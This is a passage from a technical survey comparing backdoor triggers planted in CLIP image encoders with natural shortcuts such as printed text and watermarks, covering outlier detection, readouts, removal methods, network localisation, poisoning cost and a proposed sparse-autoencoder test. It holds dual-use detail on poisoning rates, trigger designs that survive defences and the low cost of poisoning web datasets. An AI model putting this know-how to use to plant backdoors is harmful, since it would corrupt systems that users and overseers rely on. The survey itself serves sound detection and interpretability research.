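A planted artifact can look just like a natural one but affect the encoder differently. Researchers have measured where the embeddings of images with planted artifacts lie relative to others, which classifiers respond to these images, how well the association persists through further training, and which parts of the network are responsible for it. Most of these studies covered only planted artifacts, so comparisons with natural ones usually rely on results from a different model.

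### Planted images have few close neighbours

Huang and colleagues found that the embeddings of planted images in their poisoned models are outliers, lying unusually far from their nearest neighbours. The basic measure is k-dist, the distance from an embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour. They used k = 16 and drew the neighbours from a random batch of 2,048 training pairs, counting both image and caption embeddings.

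A photograph of an uncommon subject can also have a large k-dist, but then its neighbours usually do too. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) allows for this by dividing an embedding's k-dist by that of each neighbour and averaging the ratios:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Here $q$ is an embedding and $N_k(q)$ is the set of its k nearest neighbours. A value near 1 means $q$ has about as much space around it as its neighbours do, and a higher value means it has more.

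This example uses k = 3 and invented distances. A planted image lies 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 away from its three nearest neighbours, all of them clean, so its k-dist is 0.60. The neighbours have k-dists of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.30. Dividing 0.60 by each of these gives 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0, and their average, 2.5, is the planted image's SLOF. A clean image with a k-dist of 0.24, whose neighbours have the same three k-dists, has a SLOF of 1.0.

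If the batch contains three more planted images, and all four lie 0.45 apart, each has the other three as its nearest neighbours and a k-dist of 0.45. Its SLOF is then 1.0, the same as the clean image's, but its k-dist is still nearly twice as large. The two measures can therefore give conflicting results when a batch contains many planted images.

The detection score is the AUC, the probability that a random planted image gets a higher value than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%.

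| Planted in CC3M | AUC of SLOF, ResNet-50 | AUC of k-dist, ViT-B/16 | AUC of SLOF, ViT-B/16 | ASR, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.86% | 98.48% | 96.42% | 99.8% |
| Patch with unchanged captions | 97.10% | 69.22% | 71.48% | 19.0% |
| Blended image | 99.88% | 99.68% | 88.43% | 95.8% |
| Colour filter | 99.61% | 99.06% | 97.71% | 41.4% |
| Warping | 99.85% | 98.45% | 96.59% | 12.2% |
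| Three triggers with separate targets | 98.74% | 78.28% | 86.16% | 36.2% |
| One photograph, no trigger | 99.96% | 95.71% | 98.51% | 100.0% |

The patch with unchanged captions is the closest of these to a natural shortcut, and on the transformer it is the hardest to detect. The encoder learned this association weakly, with an ASR of 19.0%, but that does not seem to explain the difficulty, because the warp had an even lower ASR and a SLOF score of 96.59%. The warped images had swapped captions, which suggests that the detector responds partly to the mismatch between picture and caption. The last row supports this, since a single photograph without any trigger, paired with captions about bananas, was detected almost perfectly.

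The ResNet-50 results limit this explanation. In those results, the patch with true captions reached 97.10%, so a patch the encoder has learned well can make an image an outlier even when its caption is correct.

### How much of the isolation comes from rarity

Huang and colleagues attribute the sparse surroundings to the low poisoning rate. At a rate of 0.01%, a planted image in a batch of 1,024 is the only planted image about 90% of the time (0.9999 to the power of 1,023). Its 16th-nearest neighbour must then be a clean image, which is probably some distance away. If a logo appeared on thousands of photographs, far more batches would contain two or more of them.

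They also varied the rate for the patch, which allows a check of this explanation:

| Poisoning rate | Other planted images expected in a batch of 2,048 | AUC of k-dist | AUC of SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.75% | 99.86% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| 1% | 20 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| 5% | 102 | 100.00% | 99.87% |
| 10% | 205 | 95.39% | 63.00% |
| 10%, with k = 256 | 205 | 100.00% | 99.99% |

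At a 1% planting rate, most planted images have at least 16 other planted images in the batch. If these formed a very tight cluster, their k-dist would be smaller than that of clean images, and the AUC would fall sharply. The AUC stayed at 100%, even at a 5% rate. The k-dist of planted images does shrink as the rate rises, so rarity is part of the explanation. However, even when the batch contains many planted images, they lie further from their neighbours than clean images do from theirs, which the low rate cannot explain.

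SLOF falls to 63.00% at 10% for the same reason as in the invented example with four planted images. A planted image's neighbours are now planted too and have equally large k-dists, so the ratios are near 1. With k = 256, the neighbourhood is larger than the group of planted images, so it includes clean images again and the score recovers.

A third measure, local intrinsic dimensionality, describes how quickly neighbours accumulate as the distance from a point grows. Its AUC was 99.29% at a planting rate of 0.01% and 0.29% at 1%. With the same patch, nearly all planted images scored above the clean ones at the lower rate and below them at the higher rate, so the local geometry of planted images depends heavily on the planting rate.

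Huang and colleagues did not compute these scores for photographs with natural logos or watermarks, but they ranked all the images in CC3M and inspected the top of the list by hand. Besides the birthday cakes, they found placeholder pictures with the words "this image is no longer available", which still had the captions of the missing photographs. Both are near-identical images that recur many times, and the placeholders also have mismatched captions, so the detector gives high ranks to natural cases that already resemble planted ones. Assorted bus photographs with a watermark and correct captions would probably rank much lower. Anyone with a trained encoder could test this by comparing the k-dist of bus photographs with and without a watermark.

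### Which readouts respond

Carlini and Terzis found that their patch could control a zero-shot classifier but not a linear probe on the same embeddings, so the two evidently use different information. In the patched ResNet-50 of Huang and colleagues, the zero-shot classifier correctly classified 17.0% of clean ImageNet photographs and a linear probe 49.2%. The probe must therefore use a good deal of information that the class descriptions do not capture.

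*Beyond Native Success*, the 2026 audit by Xiang and colleagues, tested the same planted model with several readouts. They froze each ViT-B/32 and changed only the way of using it. Combinations that make no sense, such as an image trigger in a system that reads only text, count as inapplicable and not as zero. For the three plants that changed the image encoder, the results were:

| Plant | Zero-shot classifier | Classifier trained on image embeddings | Image-text retrieval |
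|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned image-text pairs | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 |
| *BadEncoder* | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 |
| Liang's BadCLIP | 0.9994 | 0.9992 | 0.0001 |

The first two columns give the share of triggered images that were assigned to the target. These results contradict the 2021 mismatch, at least for fine-tuned models on a ten-class task. The last column shows a different mismatch, between classification and retrieval.

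There is a simple reason why retrieval can be harder. Write $x'$ for a triggered image, $t^*$ for a text about the target and $s$ for their similarity. A zero-shot classifier chooses the target if

$$s(x',t^*)>s(x',t)\quad\text{for every other class description } t$$

A search for the target returns the triggered image first if

$$s(x',t^*)>s(x,t^*)\quad\text{for every other image } x \text{ in the collection}$$

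Suppose a patched photograph of a harbour has a similarity of 0.27 to "banana" and 0.20 to "harbour", while real banana photographs have a similarity of 0.30 to "banana". The classifier labels the harbour photograph "banana", but a search for bananas returns all the real banana photographs first.

This can explain a low figure, though perhaps not three identical ones. Xiang and colleagues allow retrieval to be measured by either hit rate or mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the target's rank), and they do not say which one produced these values. With 10,000 candidates, the size of the test set in their main experiments, the mean reciprocal rank cannot fall below 0.0001. The three entries may therefore be the lowest possible score, in which case they are little help in comparing the plants.

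In contrast, *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (2024) finds that the planted behaviour does carry over to text-to-image retrieval, counting a success when a triggered image is among the ten most similar to a caption about the target. The behaviour also carried over to image captions from LLaVA-1.5 with a backdoored CLIP encoder, which weakens Singh and colleagues' expectation that such backdoors would not easily transfer to LLaVA. The retrieval results conflict less than they seem to, because being in the top ten for some captions is easier to achieve, and because triggers differ, as the watermark and the striped patch did in Singh and colleagues' caption test.

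The effect of a natural artifact also depends on the readout. The truck logos misled a linear probe trained on labelled photographs that tied the logos to one class, while printed words can mislead a zero-shot classifier without any labelled data. Dependence on the readout therefore does not distinguish planted artifacts from learned shortcuts. One could compare the two directly by running the audit's readouts on unmodified CLIP, with a misleading printed word as the trigger.

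### What further training removes

Further training on clean pairs with the ordinary CLIP loss leaves planted triggers almost intact, as expected, because the trigger never appears in those pairs and the loss doesn't penalise the response to it. *CleanCLIP* adds a loss that brings together the embeddings of two altered copies of the same image, and does the same for captions. This makes the encoder organise images by features that remain after cropping and recolouring, without using the captions that tied the trigger to the target. The added loss nearly erased the effects of a warp and a blend but only halved the effect of a patch.

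Further training on "clean" pairs is a different treatment when the shortcut is a natural one, such as reading text in images. These pairs lack the planted trigger, but they still include book covers whose captions repeat the title, so training on them still rewards the encoder for reading. A fair equivalent for text would use pairs whose images contain no text.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, come closest to treating both kinds of artifact alike. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 with triggers on 10% of the training images and applied several removal methods. One of their cases uses SCAM, a collection of photographs with misleading written words. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the ASR changed as follows:

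| Trigger | Before | After CleanCLIP | After CleanerCLIP | After Perturb and Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 98.18% | 16.94% | 18.45% | 25.30% |
| Blended image | 97.34% | 31.23% | 22.67% | 18.39% |
| Physical object | 99.45% | 72.78% | 30.87% | 57.56% |
| Trigger on images with true labels | 98.67% | 78.98% | 24.78% | 41.34% |
| Written words (SCAM) | 95.34% | 69.24% | 65.13% | 54.27% |

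*CleanerCLIP*, a later method that also varies the wording of captions, separates the written words from the planted triggers most clearly. It reduced every planted trigger in the table to 31% or less but left the written words at 65%. *CleanCLIP* and *Perturb and Recover* separate them less well, because the planted physical object survived both methods about as strongly as the words did. The trigger planted on correctly labeled images also survived *CleanCLIP* much better than the square patch did, which would fit the idea that such plants are closer to natural shortcuts.

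These figures need more support before anyone relies on them. The paper calls the attack with written words training-free but also describes poisoning a model for each type of attack, so it is unclear whether the SCAM model was natural or poisoned. It also says that *Perturb and Recover* adapts prompts, but that method fine-tunes the model. For BadCLIP, two entries are identical to the second decimal place on both datasets. For the square patch, two tables give different results after *CleanCLIP* (9.12% and 12.12%).

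Persistence also depends on the planting rate. On a subset of ImageNet, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy planted a physical trigger at several rates. *CleanCLIP* left an attack success rate (ASR) of 31.34% when the planting rate was 5% and 62.30% when it was 10%, although the ASR before treatment was above 90% in both cases. An artifact may therefore be easy to remove because it was weakly planted.

A cleaner experiment would be to measure how often written words mislead untouched CLIP, apply *CleanCLIP* with its published settings, and measure again. Nobody appears to have published that result.

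### Which parts of the network carry the trigger

A vision transformer has two main kinds of component in each layer. Attention heads move information between the squares of the image, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. Leaving out a constant and the final scaling, the image embedding is a sum of what all of them contribute:

$$f(x)=\sum_{l,h}a_{l,h}(x)+\sum_{l}m_l(x)$$

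where $a_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$ and $m_l$ that of the layer's MLP. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, used this kind of decomposition to examine images with triggers. Local patches mainly affected attention heads, and perturbations of the whole image mainly affected MLPs. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* places the affected heads chiefly in the last layer.

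*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* finds the effect of a planted patch in a similar place in the larger ViT-L/14. It compares two classifiers built on CLIP, one trained on clean images and one on images with the patch. The TEXTSPAN method describes each attention head by the texts that best match its output. Adding the patch to images left these descriptions largely the same in the clean model, but in the model trained with the patch it changed them for certain heads in layers 20, 22 and 23, near the end of the network.

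Text in images is a natural counterpart to planted artifacts. *Dyslexify* (2025) trained linear probes on every layer of several CLIP models, one to identify the written word and one to identify the object. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers. Attention layers added the word information, and MLPs removed or obscured it.

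A planted patch and a printed word therefore both seem to reach the embedding through attention heads in the later part of the network, although the methods behind the two findings differ. A decomposition of the embedding counts only what each component adds directly, so it misses the contribution of an early head that detects the patch and passes the information on. This favours late layers whatever the trigger. Triggers that cover the whole image are also less like printed words, because they mainly affect MLPs, which work against text in *Dyslexify*. It is an open question whether a half-transparent watermark made of words acts more like printed text or like other whole-image triggers.

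There is no settled method for finding the heads behind natural text. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) criticises the attention-based search in *Dyslexify* as increasingly noisy in deeper models. Its own method splits the heads' output into sparse features and tests which ones cause the effect. This method could also be run on a planted patch without labels, so that the patch and natural text could be compared on the same scale.

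Planted and learned shortcuts may differ more in strength than in location. *DetectViT* (2026) reports that a prominent patch draws all the attention heads of a vision transformer to it, overriding their usual specialisation, while a faint trigger spread over the whole image captures some heads fully and others only partly. A learned shortcut such as a logo that lowers CLIP's accuracy by a few points is unlikely to capture every head, so the faint trigger probably imitates it better in this respect.

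Planted triggers also seem to be simpler. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that, for someone who knows the trigger, it is straightforward to derive a single direction that represents it. If $d$ is that direction with length 1, replacing a weight matrix $W$ by

$$W'=(I-dd^{\top})W$$

prevents the layer from writing anything along $d$. This removed the backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy. By contrast, Joseph and colleagues suppressed 495 autoencoder features and only weakened CLIP's response to text. The comparison is loose, because one direction can be the sum of many features and the models differ. But a single fixed pattern with a single target should need fewer directions than the ability to read.

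### What a sparse autoencoder might find

We found no studies that apply a sparse autoencoder to a planted trigger in CLIP. Two papers on language models suggest what such a study would have to distinguish.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switch language when a trigger appears, a harmless stand-in for a backdoor. It distinguishes features that detect the trigger from those that pass the signal on and those that produce the new output. A feature can respond reliably to the trigger without affecting the output. In CLIP, for example, an autoencoder might find a clear "checkerboard" feature, but the model might still answer "banana" after that feature is removed. Anyone scoring a feature-finding method needs to decide beforehand whether finding such a feature counts as a success.

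*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) separates the effect of the trigger from that of the modified weights by testing both models on both kinds of input. Its measure is the margin, the score of the target minus the score of the original answer. Carried over to CLIP with invented similarities, the four margins might be:

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | −0.10 | −0.07 |
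| Planted model | −0.10 | 0.08 |

In the unmodified model, the trigger raises the margin by 0.03. The new weights alone add nothing. The trigger and new weights together raise it by 0.18, so planting contributed the remaining 0.15, which is the interaction between them. One can also do this calculation separately for each autoencoder feature. A natural shortcut usually has no unmodified model to compare with, so one can measure the trigger's whole effect but not how much of it the shortcut's training data produced.

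### Whether any test could tell them apart

Khaddaj and colleagues argue from three premises that backdoors and natural features cannot be told apart in principle. The first is that a detector for a trigger is a feature like any other. The second is that calling some training images outliers requires knowing what the rest should look like. Classical statistical methods assume, for instance, that the data follow a bell-shaped distribution, but nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs. The third is that triggers can be plausible or already present in the data, as with the hats and the tennis ball. It follows that any method that successfully detects backdoors relies on some assumption about the data or the trigger.

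The density result is compatible with this. Huang and colleagues assume that planted images lie apart from clean ones in the embedding space, one of the assumptions Khaddaj and colleagues list. The assumption held for nearly all the plants tested, but was weaker for the patch with true captions on the transformer. It also failed in the other direction, when the detector ranked placeholders and birthday cakes, which nobody is known to have planted, among the most suspicious images. High AUCs show that the usual plants satisfy the assumption, but they do not affect the general argument.

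The argument rules out only a test that works for every possible plant and feature. A particular plant may still differ greatly from a particular shortcut, and finding out whether it does requires measurement.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) supports the claim of similarity with evidence from image classifiers that nobody had poisoned. It reports finding patterns in them that work like planted backdoors, including a patch in a standard VGG16 network, and concludes that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts. The doubt about the birthday cake applies here too, since a search can also find patterns that don't come from any particular training data.

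The assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues make themselves, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, can be stated exactly. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on images with a feature when $k$ training images contain it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more:

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

For a backdoor, $g$ must start low, since the trigger does nothing without training, and end high. If $g$ rises from −4 to 5 over 300 images, it gains an average of 0.03 per image, so the strength must be at least 0.03 at some point. The assumption is that this strength also exceeds that of every other feature that occurs in the same number of images.

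They tested this on small photographs in ten classes, training 100,000 classifiers on random halves of the data for each of eight kinds of plant. In seven cases, the estimated strength identified the planted images with an AUC of at least 97%. In the remaining case, where 5% of the images were planted, the AUC was 60.9%. Half of the data already contained so many triggers that one more made no difference, so the strength had fallen to zero. Training each classifier on 30% of the data instead raised the AUC to 99.34%.

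That exception matters for natural shortcuts. So many images in LAION-2B already contain a word from their caption that adding one more would change nothing. Reading text in images would therefore have almost no strength by this definition, although CLIP depends on it heavily. It is also not among the features that the assumption compares with a rare trigger. "Strongest" here means quickest to learn from a few examples, so a planted patch can be the strongest feature without being the one that most influences CLIP's output on ordinary images.

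### A verdict on each route

When pretraining pairs are poisoned with the usual recipe, a fixed patch and swapped captions, the measured differences from learned shortcuts are large. The patched training images are outliers at every poisoning rate tested, provided k is large enough. Keeping the original captions makes a plant arise more like a learned shortcut does, and on one transformer it made the images much harder to detect. However, that transformer had barely learned the association, and on ResNet-50 the images remained outliers. It seems reasonable to infer that a varied watermark with true captions and some counterexamples would come closest to a natural artifact. Measuring such a plant and a natural watermark in the same encoder would test this.

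Artifacts planted by fine-tuning resemble learned shortcuts in some measured respects. Encoder swaps showed that they sit in the image encoder, and they can influence classifiers trained on its embeddings. Studies of heads and layers place patch triggers late in the network, where CLIP also processes text. The evidence on removal is too unreliable to show that natural shortcuts are harder to erase than planted ones. A planted word such as "Watermarked" may reuse CLIP's existing features for lettering, but this remains a hypothesis. If it does, planting a word by fine-tuning could produce the closest available match to a text shortcut; otherwise, the word is just another fixed pattern with an unusually strong effect.

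Direct edits either replace an embedding or rewrite a layer. EDT's replaced embedding bears no resemblance to a learned shortcut, by construction. Nobody has measured a plant made by rewriting a layer in CLIP. Such an edit could resemble a shortcut in the layers after it if it kept the watermark's own signal and added the target's, but the earlier layers would respond to the watermark only as they did before.

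## Cost, realism and the choice of route for a test

Planting an artifact in one CLIP model can take a few seconds or several hundred GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). A useful test also needs controls and repeated runs, so the computing time per model largely determines which questions a researcher can study.

### What one planted encoder costs

Almost all of the expense of the pretraining route is the training itself, which a researcher would have to pay for even without the patch.

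| Training data | Hardware | GPU-hours per model | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M, 3 million pairs (Carlini and Terzis) | 8 Nvidia V100s | about 100 | about 12.5 hours |
| YFCC subset, 15 million pairs (Carlini and Terzis) | 8 Nvidia V100s | about 600 | about 75 hours |
| CC3M, 2.3 million pairs (Huang and colleagues) | 4 Nvidia A100s | about 100 | about 25 hours |
| CC12M, nominally 12 million pairs (Huang and colleagues) | 4 Nvidia A100s | about 400 | about 100 hours |

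With 30 epochs per model, each GPU-hour processes roughly 0.7 to 0.9 million image-text pairs. Both groups needed 100 GPU-hours for CC3M, which is odd because the A100 is the newer and faster chip. Both figures are round, and loading the images may have taken longer than the computation, so the table is only good for rough budgeting. At the same speed, 30 epochs on 400 million pairs, the size of OpenAI's dataset, would take about 13,000 to 17,000 GPU-hours.

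The best-known times for the routes that need less compute come from an ordinary vision transformer classifier, not CLIP. Guo and colleagues planted a trigger in it, which took 19.47 hours by fine-tuning on ImageNet and 0.00 hours (less than 18 seconds before rounding) with their lookup method, EDT. Their comparison doesn't give the number of GPUs, so the 19.47 hours can't be converted to GPU-hours. Fine-tuning time also depends on the dataset, and was only 2.38 hours on traffic signs.

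The pretraining speed gives a rough estimate of how long fine-tuning CLIP takes. Singh and colleagues trained on 400,000 pairs for five epochs, or 2 million presentations in total. This should take two to three GPU-hours for an encoder of the size in the table. *BadEncoder* used 10 million triggered images, so its recipe would need at least 11 GPU-hours, and probably much more because of its small batches and extra passes through the encoder.

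Running the feature-finding method can take more compute than planting the artifact. Dreyer and colleagues needed 3 hours on V100s to train a sparse autoencoder for a ViT-B/32, 6 hours for a ViT-B/16 and 16 hours for a ViT-L/14. For the much larger ViT-H/14, they needed 12 hours on A100s. Collecting the embeddings and the autoencoder's activations on ImageNet took another 1.5 hours for the ViT-B/16 and 5 hours for the ViT-L/14.

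### Why one curve took 10,000 GPU-hours

Carlini and Terzis report that training the models for their curve of attack success against poisoning rate took about 10,000 GPU-hours. They give the calculation as 3 × 32 × 12, for three rates and 32 models per rate, but the product is only 1,152. The 12 is presumably the hours taken to train one model. Multiplying by the eight GPUs used for each model gives 9,216 GPU-hours, which fits both their total and their figure of 100 GPU-hours per model.

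The curve was expensive because each model seems to have counted as a single success or failure. If a proportion $q$ of models succeed, the standard error of the estimate from $n$ models is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

At $q$ = 0.5, reducing the standard error to five percentage points takes 100 models, or 10,000 GPU-hours, for one point on the curve. A test of a feature-finding method mainly needs the ASR of a single model. Testing that model on 10,000 images gives its ASR to within half a percentage point and takes almost no additional compute.

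Even with the less noisy backdoor z-score, the 80 models that compared fixed and moving patches must have taken about 8,000 GPU-hours. This is probably why so few papers repeat a CLIP pretraining run with a second random seed.

### Could such data enter a web dataset?

In security research, an attack is realistic if an outsider could carry it out. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini and colleagues, concludes that an outsider could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two public collections of web images and captions, for $60. Huang and colleagues cite this paper but give the price as $10, which appears to be a mistake.

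The $60 estimate is plausible given the paper's other estimates that $1,000 would buy at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M. At those average prices, 0.01% would cost at most $200 for LAION-400M or $100 for COYO-700M, and the cheapest images would cost less than average.

The rate that Carlini and Terzis used, 0.01%, is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M, which an outsider could plant. It is also not far from rates that occur by accident, since the repeated birthday cakes make up 0.03% of CC3M. But a researcher who studies shortcuts has no reason to stop at the rates an attacker could achieve, because a picture agency can put its watermark on far more than 0.01% of images without anyone intending to mislead a model.

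### Did the model learn the artifact like everything else?

Realism can also mean that the encoder learned the artifact in the same way as its other features. EDT fails this standard because the encoder learns nothing when the lookup is added. It is still realistic as an attack, since Guo and colleagues assume only that someone downloads a public model, adds the lookup and publishes the result. A faint watermark on correctly captioned photographs, with many exceptions, is a realistic shortcut but would make a poor attack, because it would rarely change a prediction.

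Poisoned pretraining is the most realistic route by this second standard. The encoder trains on the planted pairs with the same loss as all the others, from the first epoch, while it is still forming its features. Fine-tuning can use the same loss, but it starts when most features are already in place. It is unknown whether this difference matters for a feature-finding method. One could test this by planting the same logo both ways, adjusting the doses until the ASRs match, and comparing how easily the method finds it.

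Pretraining takes most of the budget and makes the training process realistic, but swapped captions and a fixed patch still produce an unusual feature. A researcher who can afford pretraining should therefore also consider an artifact that varies between images and has true captions, so that the data is realistic too.

### Twelve trojans in an ImageNet classifier

The closest precedent for a complete test is *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. Its main network was a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet labels, not a CLIP model. Two epochs of fine-tuning on poisoned data planted the trojans and lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

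| Type of trigger | Examples | Poisoning rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 1 in 3,000 | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| Style of the whole image | jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 1 in 3,000 | 82.0% to 100% |
| Object already in the photograph | fork, apple, sandwich, donut | about 1 in 1,500 | 30.8% to 42.8% |

The patches were large, 64 × 64 pixels or about 8% of the image. They appeared in random places with varying colours and added noise, and their edges were blurred so that the network could not just learn to detect a sharp border. These precautions would carry over to CLIP without extra work.

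Half of the patch and style trojans worked only on one class of image. A green star, for example, made the network label a wallet as an orangutan. For each training image of a wallet that was given the star and the wrong label, an image of another class was given the star and kept its correct label. The network therefore had to learn a trigger with exceptions, and the star still worked 98.0% of the time. Adding such exceptions is an easy way to make a planted artifact less than perfectly predictive, and most of the CLIP plants don't have them.

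Objects already in the photographs were much weaker triggers, even at twice the poisoning rate. Forks, for example, look different between pictures, and an automatic detector chose which photographs to relabel, so it may have missed some forks and mistaken other things for forks. These object-triggered trojans are the most natural of the twelve, and their low success rates suggest that it is hard to make a trojan both realistic and strong.

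The benchmark then tested whether people could recognise a trigger from a tool's output. A hundred people saw pictures a tool had produced and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best tool, they were right 49% of the time. If those who did not recognise the trigger guessed at random, people recognised it only about 42% of the time, because 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.125 is about 0.49. This is a modest result, given that the right answer was on the list and most of the triggers work more than 90% of the time.

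### What the 2024 competition added

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes other teams' attempts to beat the 49%. Yun's team set a new record with an image generator fine-tuned to produce likely triggers. Together, methods from the benchmark and the competition helped people find every patch and object trigger, but style triggers remained hard to find.

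The teams also had to name the four secret triggers, without a list of options:

| Secret trigger | Target class | Success rate | Teams that named it, of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 |
| Spoon | lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 |
| Carrot | drum | 32.2% | 3 |
| Potted plant | punching bag | 40.0% | 3 |

The two weaker triggers were found more often than the two stronger ones. Four triggers and five teams are too few to establish a trend, but the results give reason to doubt that a stronger artifact is always easier to find. One wrong answer for the potted plant was "boxing gloves", which are obviously associated with punching bags. A trigger may be hard to identify simply because another object naturally goes with the target class and is a plausible guess.

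Two teams named all four triggers, and both compared the modified network with a clean one that had no trojans. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, ranked concepts by how much more strongly the modified network responded to them than the clean one did. Yun's team compared the two networks' predictions. For natural shortcuts, there is seldom a clean copy to compare against, so a test should score methods that use one separately from the rest.

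All the networks in the competition were image classifiers too. Two of the teams used CLIP, but only to handle text descriptions. Searching CLIP itself is harder in one respect, because the search may have to find both the artifact and the concept linked to it. In the competition, the classifier had 1,000 fixed outputs and the organisers kept only the triggers secret, so the teams could concentrate on four known classes.

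*RaVL* is the best template here among the CLIP evaluations that already use planted associations, because it scored discovery methods on models with known correlations. *RaVL*, *CLIP-Inspector* and the tests by Huang and colleagues did not measure how well a sparse autoencoder recovers a known artifact from CLIP's embeddings.

### A test with a budget

Suppose a researcher has a method that trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings and returns a ranked list of suspicious components, and wants to know how weak an association can get before the method misses it. The cheapest route is to fine-tune a released ViT-B/16 on 400,000 image-text pairs.

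The artifact is a half-transparent logo made of coloured shapes, placed at random. It contains no letters, because CLIP already responds to text. There are five different logos, each with its own target concept, and each gets its own random seed:

| Group | Images with the logo | Captions of those images | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 40, 200 or 2,000 | about the target concept | 15 |
| Unrelated logo | 40, 200 or 2,000 | left as they were, on any subject | 15 |
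| Unmodified | none | none changed | 5 |

The poisoning rates are 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.5%. Singh and colleagues got an attack success rate (ASR) of 92% at 0.05% and more than 99% at 0.5% with a striped patch in a ResNet-50, so the two higher rates have a good chance of working. The lowest rate may fail, which is useful because the series should include models in which the logo has little or no effect. The researcher measures the ASR and clean accuracy of every model before running the method, and also measures how the original checkpoint responds to each logo.

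The "unmodified" copies are fine-tuned in the same way on the same images and captions, but without a logo. The encoders in the unrelated group are trained on the logo as often as the planted ones, but the logo is not correlated with the caption. If the method reports the logo equally often in the unrelated and planted groups, it is detecting an unusual pattern rather than a spurious association.

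| Item | Hours per model | Total for 35 models |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3 | 105 |
| Training the autoencoder and collecting activity | 7.5 | 262.5 |
| Measuring ASR and clean accuracy | 1 | 35 |
| **Total** | 11.5 | about 400 |

The fine-tuning time is the estimate from above, the autoencoder times are from Dreyer and colleagues, assuming one GPU per run, and the last hour is an allowance. The whole design would take as many GPU-hours as four pretraining runs on CC3M. Pretraining all 35 models instead would raise the total to about 3,800 GPU-hours and would probably require higher poisoning rates for a ViT-B/16.

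Five models per rate can reveal little more than a large difference. If the method finds the logo in all five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate has a lower limit of 48%. If it finds the logo in ten out of ten, the lower limit is 69%. Pooling the controls gives a better estimate of the false-report rate, since the upper limit would be about 17% if there were no false reports in 20 models.

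These intervals treat the models as independent, which is a generous assumption because all 35 start from the same checkpoint and share its peculiarities. Repeating part of the design on a second checkpoint would show more about whether the result generalizes than adding seeds to the first. Planting several logos in each model would produce more test cases for the same money, but the logos could interfere with one another, and a failed autoencoder would spoil every case in its model.

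The researcher should write down the scoring rules before seeing any output. The competition accepted "wooden spoon" for "spoon" and "flowerpot" for "potted plant", and a logo of coloured shapes leaves more room for such judgements. People who don't know the answer could choose the logo from eight options, as in the ImageNet benchmark. The rules should also set how many components the method may return, because a list of 10,000 would include almost anything.

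### How few artifact images the autoencoder sees

One weakness of the design is that an autoencoder can learn a direction for the logo only if its own training data includes images with the logo. Dreyer and colleagues train theirs on ImageNet, which has no images containing any of the five logos, so the researcher has to add images that do.

ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million images. Dreyer and colleagues train for 30 epochs, but each epoch uses a random tenth of the images, so the autoencoder sees 3.84 million images in total, or each image three times on average. If the logo is on 0.01% of them, the numbers are small:

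| Share of images with the logo | Images in the set | Seen per epoch | Seen in the whole training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 128 | 13 | 384 |
| 0.05% | 640 | 64 | 1,920 |
| 0.5% | 6,400 | 640 | 19,200 |
| 1% | 12,800 | 1,280 | 38,400 |

At the lowest rate, about five of the 128 images never appear, because each image has a 4.2% chance ($0.9^{30}$) of being left out of all 30 random tenths.

Training may also not give the logo one of the dictionary's 30,000 directions, because a direction for something so rare does little to lower the total reconstruction error. At most 64 directions are active for any one image, so the average direction is active on at most 64 / 30,000 = 0.21% of images, or about 2,700, which is 21 times the number with the logo. If a direction for the logo and an average direction reduce the error equally on each image where they are active, the average direction lowers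 the total error 21 times as much.

Rarity doesn't rule such a direction out. A planted association can shift an embedding a long way, so the gain per image may be larger than average. But later steps of the analysis can still remove it. Dreyer and colleagues discard components active on fewer than 20 images, which left 17,455 of the 30,000 for the ViT-L/14. A component that responds only to the logo would pass this filter if the researcher counts its activity on all 1.28 million images. In a sample of 50,000, the logo would appear about five times, so the filter would remove that component.

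It is better to train two autoencoders for each model, one on data with the logo at the rate used for planting and one on data enriched so that 1% of images carry it. If only the enriched one finds the logo, then the encoder does represent it, and the other autoencoder probably missed it because it had too few examples. The enriched autoencoder alone would not be a realistic test, because enriching the data requires knowing the shortcut in advance. Training the second set would add about 260 hours for all 35 models, or about 110 for the 15 planted ones.

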